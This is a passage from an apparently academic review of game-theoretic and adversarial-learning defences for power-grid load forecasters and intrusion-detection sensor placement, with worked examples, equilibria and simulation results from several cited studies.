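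The independence assumption, on the other hand, understates how much the attacker can earn. Suppose the real-time price is 10 dollars per megawatt-hour above the day-ahead price for twelve hours each day and 10 dollars below it for the other twelve. The average gap is zero, so shifting the forecast by a constant amount earns nothing. An attacker who lowers the forecast by 10 megawatt-hours in each of the first twelve hours and raises it by 10 in each of the others earns 2,400 dollars a day, if the attack doesn't change the prices. Barreto and Koutsoukos let the attacker repeat a pattern of errors every 24 hours, so he could exploit a daily price pattern like this.

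### The game over meters

The game leaves prices behind and counts only how far the attack moves the forecast. There are $m$ meters. The defender uses meter $k$ with probability $\rho^d_k$, and these probabilities add up to $m_d$, the average number of meters in a forecast. The attacker falsifies meter $k$ with probability $\rho^a_k$, and his probabilities add up to at most $m_a$, his attack budget. A false reading does harm only if the forecast uses that meter. The players draw independently, so the expected number of false readings in the forecast is

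$$\lambda(\rho^d,\rho^a) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \rho^d_k\,\rho^a_k.$$

Let $S$ be the actual number and $\delta(S)$ the resulting shift in the forecast, which Barreto and Koutsoukos call the impact. They assume that the impact depends only on how many false readings the forecast uses, not on which meters they come from. They also assume that it is increasing and concave, so that each further false reading adds something, but less than the one before. The attacker maximises the expected impact and the defender minimises it, which makes the game zero-sum:

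$$\min_{\rho^d}\ \max_{\rho^a}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\delta(S)].$$

To solve it, they replace the expected impact $\mathbb{E}[\delta(S)]$ with $\delta(\lambda)$, the impact of the expected number. When $\delta$ is concave, the first is never larger than the second (Jensen's inequality), so the defender is working with an upper bound on the expected impact. For example, if the impact is $\sqrt{S}$ and $S$ is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the expected impact is 1, while the impact of the average, 2, is about 1.41.

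The simplified game is easy, because $\delta$ is increasing and the players are therefore just fighting over $\lambda$. The attacker's best response is to falsify the $m_a$ meters that the defender uses most often. Their probabilities must average at least $m_d/m$, since that is the average over all the meters and these are the largest. So $\lambda$ is at least $m_a m_d/m$, and the defender reaches this minimum by treating every meter alike:

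$$\rho^d_k = \frac{m_d}{m} \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Suppose a forecast uses 50 of 100 meters on average, and the attacker can falsify 20. If the defender always uses the same 50 meters, all 20 false readings enter the forecast. If the defender uses half the meters with probability 0.8 each and the rest with probability 0.2 each, 16 enter on average. Using every meter with probability 0.5 reduces the average to 10.

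If the attacker had to commit first, he would also spread his effort evenly, falsifying each meter with probability $m_a/m$. The expected number would again be $m_a m_d/m$, whatever the defender did. The simplified game has the same value in either order, as expected from the minimax theorem, so moving first neither helps nor hurts the utility. The utility does need the attacker to see only the probabilities, not the meters drawn.

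Barreto and Koutsoukos prove that this solution is an approximate equilibrium of the original game, meaning that neither player can gain more than $\xi$ by changing strategy. The size of $\xi$ depends on how much the gap between $\mathbb{E}[\delta(S)]$ and $\delta(\lambda)$ can vary, and they do not give a numerical value for $\xi$.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on how many meters the forecast uses. With a square-root impact and the 100 meters above, the expected impact is about 3.14 and the approximation gives 3.16. If the forecast uses each meter with probability 0.01, the expected impact is about 0.19 and the approximation gives 0.45. The approximation is therefore poor for forecasters that use very few meters, which are the kind Barreto and Koutsoukos recommend.

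The uniform rule is better supported than the damage estimate. Unequal probabilities let the attacker choose a group of meters with a higher average chance of use. For any given average, they also make the number of false readings less variable, which raises the expected damage when the impact is concave. A defender who accepts the assumptions about $\delta$ should therefore still select all meters with equal probability, even where $\delta(\lambda)$ is a poor estimate of an attack's damage.

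### Fewer false readings, but the same share

Under the uniform rule, the share of the forecast's inputs that are false is

$$\frac{\lambda}{m_d} = \frac{m_a}{m},$$

which does not depend on $m_d$. Using half the meters halves the number of false readings and also halves the number of honest ones. In the example, 20 percent of the inputs are false whether the utility reads 100 meters, 50 or 10. Barreto and Koutsoukos state this openly, and it raises the question of whether random selection achieves anything at all.

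Choosing meters at random does not reduce the average error that an attacker causes in a simple linear predictor. Suppose the utility forecasts the next hour's demand by adding up the current readings of all 100 meters, and the attacker makes 20 of them read too low by $b$. The forecast is then too low by $20b$. If the utility instead picks 50 meters at random and doubles their sum to account for the missing half, on average 10 of the 50 are false. Each false reading lowers the forecast by $2b$, so the average error is still $20b$.

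The utility is slightly worse off than before. The number of false meters among the 50 varies from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of about 2, so the error is often as low as $16b$ or as high as $24b$. And on days without an attack, doubling the demand of 50 customers gives a less accurate estimate of the total than adding up all 100.

The game does not account for this because it fixes the impact function for forecasters that use the same number of meters and does not specify how the function changes with that number. A model with fewer inputs normally depends more on each of them. Barreto and Koutsoukos therefore add the condition that the defence helps only if the expected impact on the randomised forecaster is no greater than the impact on a single model that uses every meter. They test this condition by simulation because the propositions do not guarantee it.

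### An ensemble in place of random draws

There are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose 50 meters out of 100, and a utility can't train a model for each. Barreto and Koutsoukos replace the random draw with an ensemble, a small set of trained models whose outputs the utility combines. They divide the meters into equal groups. To use each meter with probability one quarter, they train four models, each on a different quarter of the meters. For a probability of three quarters, they again train four models, but each leaves out a different quarter.

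An attacker who knows the groups does best by spreading his false readings equally among them, according to a further proposition, because each additional false reading in a model adds less impact than the one before. Suppose the impact on each model is the square root of the number of false readings in its group. With 20 false readings, putting five in each quarter gives an average impact of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, while putting all 20 in one quarter gives $\sqrt{20}/4$, or about 1.12.

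The ensemble reproduces the probabilities of the random strategy but drops the randomness. Every forecast combines all the models, which together read every meter. Once the utility has trained them, the ensemble is a single fixed predictor, and an attacker who knows it can work out how a false reading at any meter would change the forecast. Barreto and Koutsoukos say that the ensemble "introduces uncertainties that mitigate the attack's impact", but very little is hidden from the attacker in their experiments. He designs his errors from the ensemble's expected gradient, which measures how sensitive the forecast is to each input on average. Randomising can protect a defender whose draw stays secret, as in the next case, on grid transformers, but the ensemble doesn't protect the utility in this way.

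Drawing one of the trained models at random for each forecast would restore some secrecy, though perhaps not much. Barreto and Koutsoukos cite research showing that an attack designed for one neural network often works on another trained independently for the same task.

### The simulated neighbourhood

The simulation covers one summer on a distribution network with 109 residential and commercial loads, including their air conditioning, water heaters and pool pumps. The forecasters are long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a type of neural network designed for sequences. They take the last 24 hourly readings from the 109 power meters and a thermometer, and predict total demand in the next hour. The attacker can falsify readings from the meters but not from the thermometer. Barreto and Koutsoukos used 80 percent of the data to train the forecasters, 10 percent to design the attacks and 10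 percent to measure the damage.

The attacks did more damage to a network trained to minimise squared error than to one trained to minimise absolute error, so the other experiments used absolute error. For both networks, the impact was roughly concave in the number of falsified meters, as assumed in the theory.

They then compared a single model with three ensembles. Each ensemble consists of two models that read half the meters each.

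| Design | What each model predicts | How the utility combines them | Impact of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, all meters | Total demand | No combination needed | Baseline |
| Averaged ensemble | Total demand | Average | Larger than baseline |
| Half-demand ensemble | Half of total demand | Sum | Larger than baseline |
| Own-meter ensemble | Demand at its own meters | Sum | Smaller than baseline |

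The two failures fit the linear example. When a model predicts everybody's demand from half the meters, each reading must also represent a customer whose meter is left out, so a false reading has about twice the effect. Each model in the own-meter ensemble predicts demand only for the customers whose meters it uses.

The linear example doesn't explain why the own-meter ensemble also beats the single model. Two linear models that each add up their own 50 meters would together still err by $20b$, so the advantage must come from something the neural networks do differently. The single network probably learns that customers' demand rises and falls together, and so uses each meter to help predict other customers' demand. A false reading can then lower the forecast even for customers whose own meters are accurate. Splitting the task limits how far the error spreads. If so, the benefit comes mostly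 from dividing up the forecast rather than from random selection.

The own-meter ensemble resists attacks, but its average error without an attack was about 0.075, higher than that of the other three designs. It loses accuracy because it ignores neighbours' readings, which help to predict a customer's demand. In the traffic case, the drawback of the defence was instead the expense of spare detectors.

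Barreto and Koutsoukos then varied the number of meters per model within this design. With fewer meters per model, forecasts were less accurate, but attacks on 1 to 50 percent of the meters had less impact. They judge the loss of accuracy to be minor and recommend one meter per model, so that the utility forecasts each customer separately. Adding more ensembles, up to five, did not noticeably change accuracy or resilience.

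The recommendation of one meter per model goes beyond the evidence, because the plotted results only cover models with 20 to 90 meters. Barreto and Koutsoukos extrapolate to one by arguing that the error and the impact are both concave in the number of meters, so their total must be lowest at one end of the range. But in the caption of their impact plot, they describe that curve as approximately convex, and the sum of a rising convex curve and a falling curve can be lowest in the middle. The right number of meters per model might well be ten or fifteen.

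The extreme design, a model that reads only one meter, also has a drawback because the model has no other meters to compare it with. If the attacker has falsified that meter's last 24 readings, every input the model has about that customer's demand is false. A model that reads 20 meters could learn to detect when one becomes inconsistent with the others.

### How strong the simulated attacker was

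The simulated attacker picked his meters at random and optimised only the errors he injected, although the theory assumes that he best responds to the defence. Random selection is justified in the theory, because if the defender uses all meters equally and only their number matters, the attacker has no reason to prefer any of them. But real customers aren't interchangeable. The simulated loads include both homes and businesses, whose demand may differ a great deal in size and regularity. The experiment therefore measures the damage from an average set of, say, 20 meters, while a best-responding attacker would look for the most damaging set of 20.

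More recent work suggests that the difference is large. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, attack load forecasters by altering weather data. Their method finds the inputs to which the forecast is most sensitive and changes only those, ten at each step. On LSTM forecasters it raised the error on average 2.41 times as much as a standard attack that doesn't search for the most sensitive inputs, under the same limit on the size of each change. (The ten can change from step to step, so the final number of altered inputs may be higher.)

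Judging by these results, Barreto and Koutsoukos were probably right to assume diminishing returns as the attacker reaches more inputs. For one type of restaurant, going from 10 inputs to 50 made the increase in error 63 percent larger, and going from 50 to 100 added only another 8 percent. But the assumption that it doesn't matter which inputs the attacker reaches looks wrong.

The simulated attacker also had to inject the same error into every meter he controlled. With a separate error for each meter, he could have made the largest changes where the network was most sensitive.

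In another respect the attacker was too strong, because his optimisation problem puts no limit on the size of the errors and no alarm checks the readings. When Barreto and Koutsoukos compared the two training objectives, the attacks shifted the forecast by between about 0.6 and 1 on average. The sample of the neighbourhood's demand that they plot stays below about 0.8 megavolt-amperes. If the units are the same, the attacks removed most or all of the demand from the forecast, which any operator would notice. An attacker who has to stay below an alarm threshold would make smaller changes, and the four designs might not rank in the same order against him.

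Some of these simplifications weaken the attacker and others strengthen him, so the measured impacts are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the impact of a real attack. The comparison between designs is more informative than the numbers. Its most convincing finding is that results get worse when each model uses fewer meters but must still predict the total.

### Ways in that avoid the meters

To falsify readings from twenty meters, an attacker must break into each meter or into the network that connects them. Forecasts usually depend on other inputs that are easier to corrupt. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, attacked forecasts of Swiss demand by altering the temperature data, which utilities often download from an outside weather service.

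Their attacker doesn't know the forecasting model. In one version he trains a substitute on historical data, designs the attack against the substitute and uses it on the real model. In another he queries the real model with slightly different temperatures and watches how the output changes. With temperature changes of at most 4 degrees Fahrenheit, the average error of an LSTM forecaster rose from 1.51 percent to 9.04 percent with the substitute and 11.87 percent with the queries. A change of 1 degree moved some hourly forecasts by more than 500 megawatts, in a country whose load mostly lay between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts.

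Randomly selecting meters does not protect against attacks on temperature data, because the whole region shares the weather. Barreto and Koutsoukos suggest that their approach would also work against these attacks, but it would need many independent sources of temperature data. Their simulation uses one thermometer, which they assume is uncompromised.

Utilities that switch to large pretrained forecasters face the same problem. These models learn from time series of many kinds and can forecast a new series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six of them on data from energy, transport and other fields. Small changes to the input could reverse a forecast's trend, make the forecast drift, or scale it up or down. An attacker could thus choose the error he wanted instead of just making the forecast worse.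 A power generator trying to influence prices would need that control. The forecasts were most sensitive to the most recent readings, so an attacker doesn't have to falsify a long history.

The attacker can also tamper with the training data. In *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025), the attacker raises or lowers a share of the historical loads before the utility fits its model, and inflated records lead to overestimates of demand. The paper's defence is a regression method designed to tolerate corrupted records. Barreto and Koutsoukos train their ensemble on clean data, so they don't test whether it withstands this kind of attack.

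### A larger error is not always a costlier one

In the game, the attacker's payoff is the size of the shift in the forecast. Chen and colleagues fed the falsified forecasts into a simplified model of the Swiss grid with seven generators and found that the effect depended heavily on the direction of the error. Overestimates made the operator spend money starting power stations it didn't need, while underestimates left too few stations running. Over ten weeks of simulated operation with 4-degree changes, the operator had to cut off some customers on 27 to 31 percent of days, and on 86 to 90 percent of days the running stations could not raise their output fast enough to follow demand.

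Barreto and Koutsoukos mention such wider consequences, and their attacker pushes forecasts downwards. But the attacker's payoff averages the shift over all hours, so it doesn't distinguish a generator who wants a modest profit from a saboteur who wants a blackout, even though the two would attack different hours.

The shape of a forecast error can matter more than its size. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, study factories that save money by running when they expect electricity to be cheap. The attacker falsifies the inputs to the price forecast, which include forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. In one attack, the attacker maximises the forecast error. In another, the attacker tries to invert the day's price curve so that the expensive hours look cheap. The first attack produced errors two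 to three times as large, but the second cost the factories more.

This is because a factory with a fixed daily output only needs to know which hours are cheapest. The error-maximising attack tended to shift the whole day's prices up or down, and adding 20 euros to every hour's price doesn't change which hours are cheapest. A utility, however, buys the amount of power it forecasts its customers will use, so a constant shift in the forecast costs it money whenever the two market prices differ.

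Kortmann and Cramer also found that the factories still kept about 90 percent of their savings when changes to the data were limited to about a tenth of a standard deviation, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the forecasting model. They consider changes of that size the largest that a person looking at the data would overlook.

Small forecast errors matter much more during recovery from a blackout. Chao and colleagues fed their falsified forecasts into a plan for restoring power to a test network divided into four small grids. In one grid, changing four weather inputs was enough to make the second stage of the plan fail, which left 81 percent of that grid's demand without power. In another, the plan worked despite every attack. At one failed stage, the planned load was 2,822 kilowatts and the actual load was 2,844, a difference of less than 1 percent, but the equipment that keeps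 the small grid in balance couldn't adjust its output quickly enough. By the standard of Barreto and Koutsoukos's game, an attack that caused so small an error would have almost no effect.

### Training on falsified data instead

The main alternative to choosing inputs at random is adversarial training. The defender adds falsified inputs, paired with the correct answers, to the training data so that the model learns to forecast sensibly despite them. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) were the first to try this on load forecasts, in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*. They generated the false data using simple rules, such as doubling a few hours' readings or gradually ramping them up and down.

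They had decided in advance to accept an average error below 10 percent without an attack, and the settings they chose raised it from 7.6 percent to between 9.7 and 9.8 percent. The adversarially trained models did better than the ordinary model under strong attacks, including those made with methods not used in training, but slightly worse under weak ones. Allowing a larger error in normal operation improved protection against strong attacks and further worsened the results under weak ones. The own-meter ensemble involves a similar trade-off. With either defense, the utility accepts less accurate forecasts every day to protect against an attack that may never happen.

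That loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, also treat the problem as a zero-sum Stackelberg game, but their attacker has to avoid setting off an alarm. They alternate between searching for damaging attacks on the current model and training the model on them, a method covered in a later section. On one customer's electricity use, the average error without an attack fell slightly, from 48.2 to 46.4 kilowatts, which they attribute to less overfitting. Kortmann and Cramer, by contrast, cite studies of solar and wind forecasts in which adversarial training reduced accuracy.

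The gain in robustness is less clear. Anand and Pappas report an improvement of about 10 percent over ordinary adversarial training, which uses a fixed limit on the size of the changes instead of the alarm. This figure compares the error per unit of attack size, which was 0.35 with their method and 0.39 with ordinary adversarial training. Their method's total error under attack was higher, 225 against 154, because the alarm let larger attacks through. They don't report the original model's error under attack on the electricity data, so one can't tell how much the training helped.

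For three other datasets they do give it, and the results are mixed. On river flows, the training reduced the error under attack from 12.1 to 10.1, but it reduced the error without an attack more, from 10.6 to 7.4. The attack added about 1.4 to the error before the training and about 2.8 after it, so the training made the forecaster more accurate but not less sensitive to attacks.

They also show that an attacker doesn't need access to the model. If the forecaster behaves almost linearly for small changes, as accurate forecasters of this type tend to, the attacker can use past data to calculate how far to scale the readings without triggering the alarm. On the electricity data, the resulting forecast errors were in the same range as those from attacks that used the model's gradients with small or moderate step sizes. On the three other datasets, they were larger than those from a gradient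 attack. Together with the substitute models of Chen and colleagues, these results weaken the case for any defence that relies on keeping the predictor secret.

Adversarial training may not be practical for the large pretrained forecasters. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, note that it can be expensive for models of this size and can overfit to the attacks used in training. They assume that the utility can't alter the model, so they screen its inputs instead. A detector made up of several small models checks them for signs of tampering. If it rejects a stretch of readings, a repair step smooths them, using a similar stretch from the same customer's clean history to decide how much.

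The best version of the detector scored above 0.91 on every combination of dataset and attack, on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. Another version scored as low as 0.78. The repair reduced the distortion in the readings by 35 to 83 percent, and detection and repair together took about 8 milliseconds. This approach lowers both the amount of false data and its share of the inputs, whereas random selection lowers only the amount.

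The defence works least well on unusual days. During rare events, the customer's history contained a suitable match for only 55 percent of the rejected readings, and about 10 percent of the repairs the system attempted made the forecast noticeably worse. Heatwaves are rare events, and a low forecast does the most harm during them, so an attacker who can choose when to act would probably wait for one. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows in general how the defence works, but both attack methods in their tests come from earlier work, and neither was designed to evade this detector.

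## Hiding which sensors are switched on

The forecasting ensemble always reads every meter, so an attacker who knows the model has nothing left to guess. A defender who randomly chooses which sensors to switch on each time can hide that choice, but how much this helps depends on what the attacker can see. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this by keeping both players' options fixed and varying only what the attacker sees: nothing, the exact sensor configuration, or only the probabilities from which the defender draws it.

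The sensors in this game watch for an intruder directly instead of supplying data for a forecast. The site is a network whose nodes are entrances, junctions and targets, and whose edges are the corridors between them. The defender can put at most one sensor on an edge, and chooses each sensor's type and whether it processes its own data or sends them to a shared server. A configuration $z$ lists these choices for the whole network. Its cost must fit the budget, the data sent to the server must fit its capacity, and the chance that at least one sensor raises a false alarm must stay below a limit. The false-alarm limit can restrict the number of sensors even when the budget doesn't. With ten sensors that each have a 0.55 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5.4 percent.

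The attacker picks a route from an entrance to a target. If $p_e(z)$ is the probability that he sets off the sensor on edge $e$, he gets through route $r$ undetected with probability

$$q_r(z) = \prod_{e \in r} \big(1 - p_e(z)\big).$$

The attacker can attack several targets at once, with one route to each, or not attack and get a payoff of 0. An undetected attack benefits him and harms the defender, and a detected one does the opposite. Payoffs add up over the targets.

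### One sensor and two routes

Suppose two separate routes lead to two targets and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected attack on either target gives the defender -1 and the attacker 3, and a detected attack gives the defender 1 and the attacker -1. The table lists the defender's payoff first.

| | Attack by route 1 | Attack by route 2 | Attack by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No sensor** | -1, 3 | -1, 3 | -2, 6 |
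| **Sensor on route 1** | 1, -1 | -1, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Sensor on route 2** | -1, 3 | 1, -1 | 0, 2 |

If the attacker can see the sensor, he takes the other route and the defender gets -1. If the two move at the same time, no pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium. If the sensor is on route 1, the attacker prefers to use only route 2, but then the defender prefers to have the sensor on route 2, and the same reasoning applies with the routes swapped. Leaving the sensor uninstalled isn't part of an equilibrium either, because the attacker would use both routes and the defender would then want to install it.

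If the defender places the sensor by coin toss and the attacker knows only the odds, each route gives the attacker an average payoff of $\tfrac12(3) + \tfrac12(-1) = 1$. He therefore uses both routes, and the defender gets 0 wherever the sensor is.

Hiding the sensor raises the defender's payoff from -1 to 0 because the attacker makes a second attack, which he would not have made if he had seen the sensor. The sensor catches it, and the defender counts that as a gain of 1. One attack succeeds whether or not the sensor is hidden, so an operator who gets nothing from catching intruders would be no better off. If the attacker could attack only one target, hiding the sensor would again raise the defender's payoff from -1 to 0, but the reason would be that half the attacks fail.

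The coin doesn't have to be fair. The attacker keeps using both routes as long as each has the sensor less than three quarters of the time, and any odds in that range give the defender 0. This flexibility comes from the symmetry of the example. If the defender's payoffs at the first target are -1.1 and 1.1 instead, the defender gains by moving the odds towards route 1, up to the limit of three quarters, where the payoff is 0.05. At that limit the attacker is indifferent about using route 1. If he skips it, the defender gets -0.5, whereas a fair coin gives 0 without that risk. Bulinski and colleagues found the same instability in almost every optimal mixed commitment.

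Under pessimistic tie-breaking, the defender had no best commitment in the opening section's payoff table. Lin and colleagues find the same problem with a single route, which the defender monitors perfectly with probability $p$. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets -1. If the sensor detects it, the attacker gets -1 and the defender gets 3. The attacker strikes when $p$ is below one half, which gives the defender an expected payoff of $-1 + 4p$. This approaches 1 as $p$ approaches one half. At exactly one half the attacker is indifferent, so under pessimistic tie-breaking he stays away and the defender's payoff drops to 0.

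This defender wants to be attacked, so it leaves the route open slightly more than half the time to attract an attack. This goal would suit a police operation better than a power station. If catching an intruder were worth 0 instead of 3, the defender would monitor more than half the time, nobody would attack, and an optimal strategy would exist.

### Finding a way past the sensors

Against a configuration he can see, the attacker's problem is easy. He wants the route with the largest product of probabilities $1 - p_e(z)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each edge gets the length

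$$w_e(z) = -\log\big(1 - p_e(z)\big),$$

and the safest route is the shortest one. Suppose one route passes three sensors that each detect an intruder 30 percent of the time, and another passes a single sensor that does so 58 percent of the time. The lengths are about 1.07 and 0.87, so the attacker prefers the single strong sensor, which he passes with probability 0.42 instead of 0.34. Dijkstra's algorithm, which navigation software also uses, finds the shortest route to every target in one run. The attacker then includes each target whose expected payoff is positive.

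This stops working when the attacker knows only the probabilities of the configurations. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the attacker chooses a left or right branch at each of two stages. Perfect sensors cover both left branches half the time and both right branches the other half. An attacker who stays on one side succeeds half the time, but one who switches sides always fails.

Each branch on its own is open half the time. Whether the second left branch is safe depends on whether the attacker went left before, and a fixed length for each edge can't express that. If going left twice has a positive chance of success, both left branches must have finite lengths, and the same applies to both right branches. A route that switches sides would then also have a finite length, which would imply a positive chance of success, but its real chance is zero.

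The correlation comes from drawing the whole configuration at once. It helps the defender by closing two of the four routes completely. If the defender instead tossed a separate coin for each stage, every route would succeed a quarter of the time. But the attacker's best chance would fall from a half to a quarter, so correlation can also help an attacker who knows about it.

Lin and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's exact best response to a hidden configuration is NP-hard, even if he uses only one route and has a complete list of the possible configurations. They start from the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In their construction, the attacker faces a chain of forks, one for each node, and his choice of branch assigns the node to a group. The defender's configurations make his chance of getting through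 proportional to the number of links between the groups, so finding the best route would also solve the division problem.

### Computing the hidden defence

If the game is small enough to write down as a table, the defender can find the best mixed commitment efficiently. Conitzer describes the standard method, which solves one linear program for each attacker action $a$. With $\sigma(z)$ for the probability of configuration $z$, the program is

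$$\max_{\sigma} \sum_z \sigma(z)\,U_D(z,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_z \sigma(z)\big[U_A(z,a) - U_A(z,a')\big] \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } a',$$

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to one. The constraints make $a$ a best response, and the objective finds the defender's best mixture among those that lead to it. The defender then keeps the best result over all $a$. In the two-route example, making the attacker use both routes gives at most 0. Making him use only route 2 requires the sensor to be on route 1 at least three quarters of the time and gives at most -0.5. No mixture keeps him away from both, so the answer is 0.

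Nobody knows a comparably efficient method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. If the table is available, the defender's calculation is therefore easier when the defender moves first and the attacker can see the probabilities.

On a network, the table can become too large to use. With three types of sensor and the option of leaving an edge empty, a network of 20 edges has about a trillion configurations before the budget rules any out. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best visible configuration is NP-hard, even with one type of perfect sensor and a simple limit on the number of sensors. Finding the best mixed commitment is also NP-hard. They prove this using a case where the attacker always attacks every target, so the defender only has to choose the most valuable set of sensors that fits the budget. This is the knapsack problem, which does not involve secrecy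 and is one of the more manageable NP-hard problems in practice.

RADAR, one of the two proposed algorithms, looks for a good visible configuration. It starts with the strongest sensor on every edge, which usually exceeds the limits, and downgrades or removes sensors until the configuration fits. At each step it makes the change that reduces the excess most for the smallest loss of payoff. It then tries upgrades and swaps, keeping those that improve the result. Before scoring a configuration, it recomputes the attacker's best routes, which takes little time because they are shortest paths.

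RGR handles the games in which the attacker cannot see the configuration. It starts with short lists of configurations and attacks, solves that small game, and searches for new actions that would give either player a better result against the solution. RADAR supplies new configurations. RGR finds new routes by collecting the best ones against each configuration the defender might draw, and by looking for short routes after averaging each edge's length over those configurations. It repeats this process until it finds nothing to add or reaches a limit on rounds.

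Lin and colleagues tested both on networks of four to eight nodes, which are small enough to solve exactly. They report the gaps as percentages of the range between the defender's best and worst payoffs.

| Problem | Method | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible configuration | RADAR | 3.64% | 48.36% |
| Visible configuration | RADAR without upgrades and swaps | 8.71% | 75.47% |
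| Visible configuration | Adding one sensor at a time | 42.85% | 77.99% |
| Mixed Nash | RGR | 0.466% | 15.69% |
| Mixed Stackelberg | RGR | 0.433% | 4.34% |

Adding sensors one at a time does badly, probably for the same reason that it failed at the first step in the traffic case. If a target has two open routes, a sensor on one of them doesn't help because the attacker takes the other. The method then stops, although two sensors together would have helped. RADAR avoids this by starting with sensors everywhere.

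RADAR found the exact optimum in 47.3 percent of 3,500 cases, averaging a third of a millisecond, compared with 19 milliseconds for checking every configuration. The largest gap shows that an operator shouldn't rely on it without comparing several solutions. RGR's largest Nash gap came in a run where its own checks found no possible improvement, although the true equilibrium might have been a different one. On networks with nine or ten nodes, there was no exact solution to compare with.

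The attacker's problem was easy to solve on these networks, so a defender can't rely on its NP-hardness for protection. Together, the two methods found an exact best response in 992 of 1,000 cases, while the best routes against individual configurations were enough in only 53.8 percent. But the averaging method would work less well with perfect sensors, because an edge that has one even occasionally gets an infinite average length. The strongest sensors tested detected at most about 80 percent of intruders.

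These tests measure how well the algorithms solve each game, not how much the defender gains from hiding. The two-route example is still the clearest evidence of that gain.

*Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi, 2025) studies a related zero-sum game in which the defender chooses which way each sensor points. The number of combined choices grows exponentially with the number of sensors, so the paper uses the structure of the payoffs to divide the computation. It also gives methods for a defender who doesn't know how well the sensors detect intruders and has to estimate the equilibrium from sensor feedback.

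### When it makes no difference whether the attacker watches

An operator often can't tell whether an attacker has studied the defence. This uncertainty matters less if the best strategy against an attacker who knows the probabilities also works well against one who knows nothing.

Von Stengel and Zamir found that a mixed commitment gives the leader, here the defender, at least as much as any Nash equilibrium. With strong tie-breaking, this holds because the defender can commit to its Nash mixture. Every attack used in the equilibrium is a best response to that mixture, and strong tie-breaking selects the best response that gives the defender the most. The defender therefore gets at least its average payoff over the equilibrium attacks, which is its Nash payoff.

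Lin and colleagues need a stronger condition for the two payoffs to be equal in every case. At every target, the defender's payoff must be the attacker's payoff multiplied by the same negative number $-\lambda$, whether or not the sensors detect the attacker. The game is then zero-sum apart from the players' payoff units, and the defender's gain from hiding the configuration is exactly $\lambda$ times the attacker's loss.

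A weaker condition still limits the difference. Suppose detection changes the defender's payoff by $\lambda$ times as much as the attacker's, in the opposite direction, with the same $\lambda$ at every target. The sum $U_D + \lambda U_A$ then depends only on which targets the attacker chooses. The defender's Stackelberg and Nash payoffs differ by at most the range of this sum over all attacks.

In the two-route example, $\lambda$ is one half and the sum is 0.5 per target, so the Stackelberg and Nash payoffs could differ by up to 1, but both are 0. In the example with the bait, $\lambda$ is 2 and the sum is 1 if the attacker strikes and 0 if he stays away, so the limit is again 1, and here the payoffs do differ by 1. The Stackelberg payoff is 1 with strong tie-breaking. The Nash payoff is 0 because a defender who expected an attack would monitor all the time, and the attacker would stay away.

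In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) study games in which the attacker strikes one target. They show that if any guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group, every optimal mixed commitment for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender can then use such a commitment without knowing whether the attacker is watching. This result can fail when the attacker strikes several targets at once. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026), which places hidden tests in quantum computations, reviews this work and reports that Nash equilibria in such games can be computed in polynomial time, while computing the optimal commitment is NP-hard.

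When the attacker can see which sensors are on, a pure Stackelberg outcome is a Nash equilibrium only if the defender would not want to change the configuration after learning where the attack will come. The sensor on route 1 and the attack by route 2 form a pure Stackelberg outcome but not a Nash equilibrium, because the defender would move the sensor if the attack stayed the same.

### Switching between sets of sensors on a power grid

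*Moving Target Defense for Robust Monitoring of Electric Grid Transformers* applies hidden activation to sensors that are already installed. A moving-target defence keeps changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned about it may be out of date. When a high-voltage transformer is failing, it sends out a signal that sensors up to two steps away on the grid can detect, and the operator has to identify the transformer from the combination of sensors that respond.

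Each transformer must trigger at least one sensor, and no two may trigger the same combination. Three sensors can form seven combinations, so they can distinguish at most seven transformers. On a standard test grid with 14 connection points, five transformers and 40 possible sensor positions, three well-placed sensors are enough.

If the attacker disables one of the three sensors, the operator can no longer tell some transformers apart. The operator therefore installs several minimal sets that have no sensor in common and switches on one set at a time, so that one disabled sensor affects only one set. The small grid has room for four such sets, or twelve sensors. Some grids have room for only one, because if just one position can pick up a certain transformer's signal, every set needs a sensor there.

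Finding the largest number of separate sets is NP-hard. The paper's exact method solves an integer program for one set, then two, and so on until no more fit. A faster method finds one set, removes its positions and repeats. On the largest grid, with 2,383 connection points, the faster method took 15 seconds and found two sets, while the exact method took 291 seconds and found three.

The operator chooses the probability of switching on each set of sensors. The attacker knows these probabilities and disables one sensor. The operator's payoff is the total value of the transformers it can still identify. The attacker's payoff is the value of those the operator can't identify, minus the cost of reaching the sensor, so the game isn't zero-sum. As above, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is found by solving one linear program per attack. The small grid needs twelve programs with four probabilities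 each. Almost all the computation is spent finding the sets.

Simulations with random transformer values and attack costs compared the equilibrium with choosing every set equally often.

| Connection points in grid | Separate sets | Equal probabilities | Equilibrium | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 18.65 | 20.72 | 11% |
| 30 | 4 | 27.25 | 29.90 | 10% |
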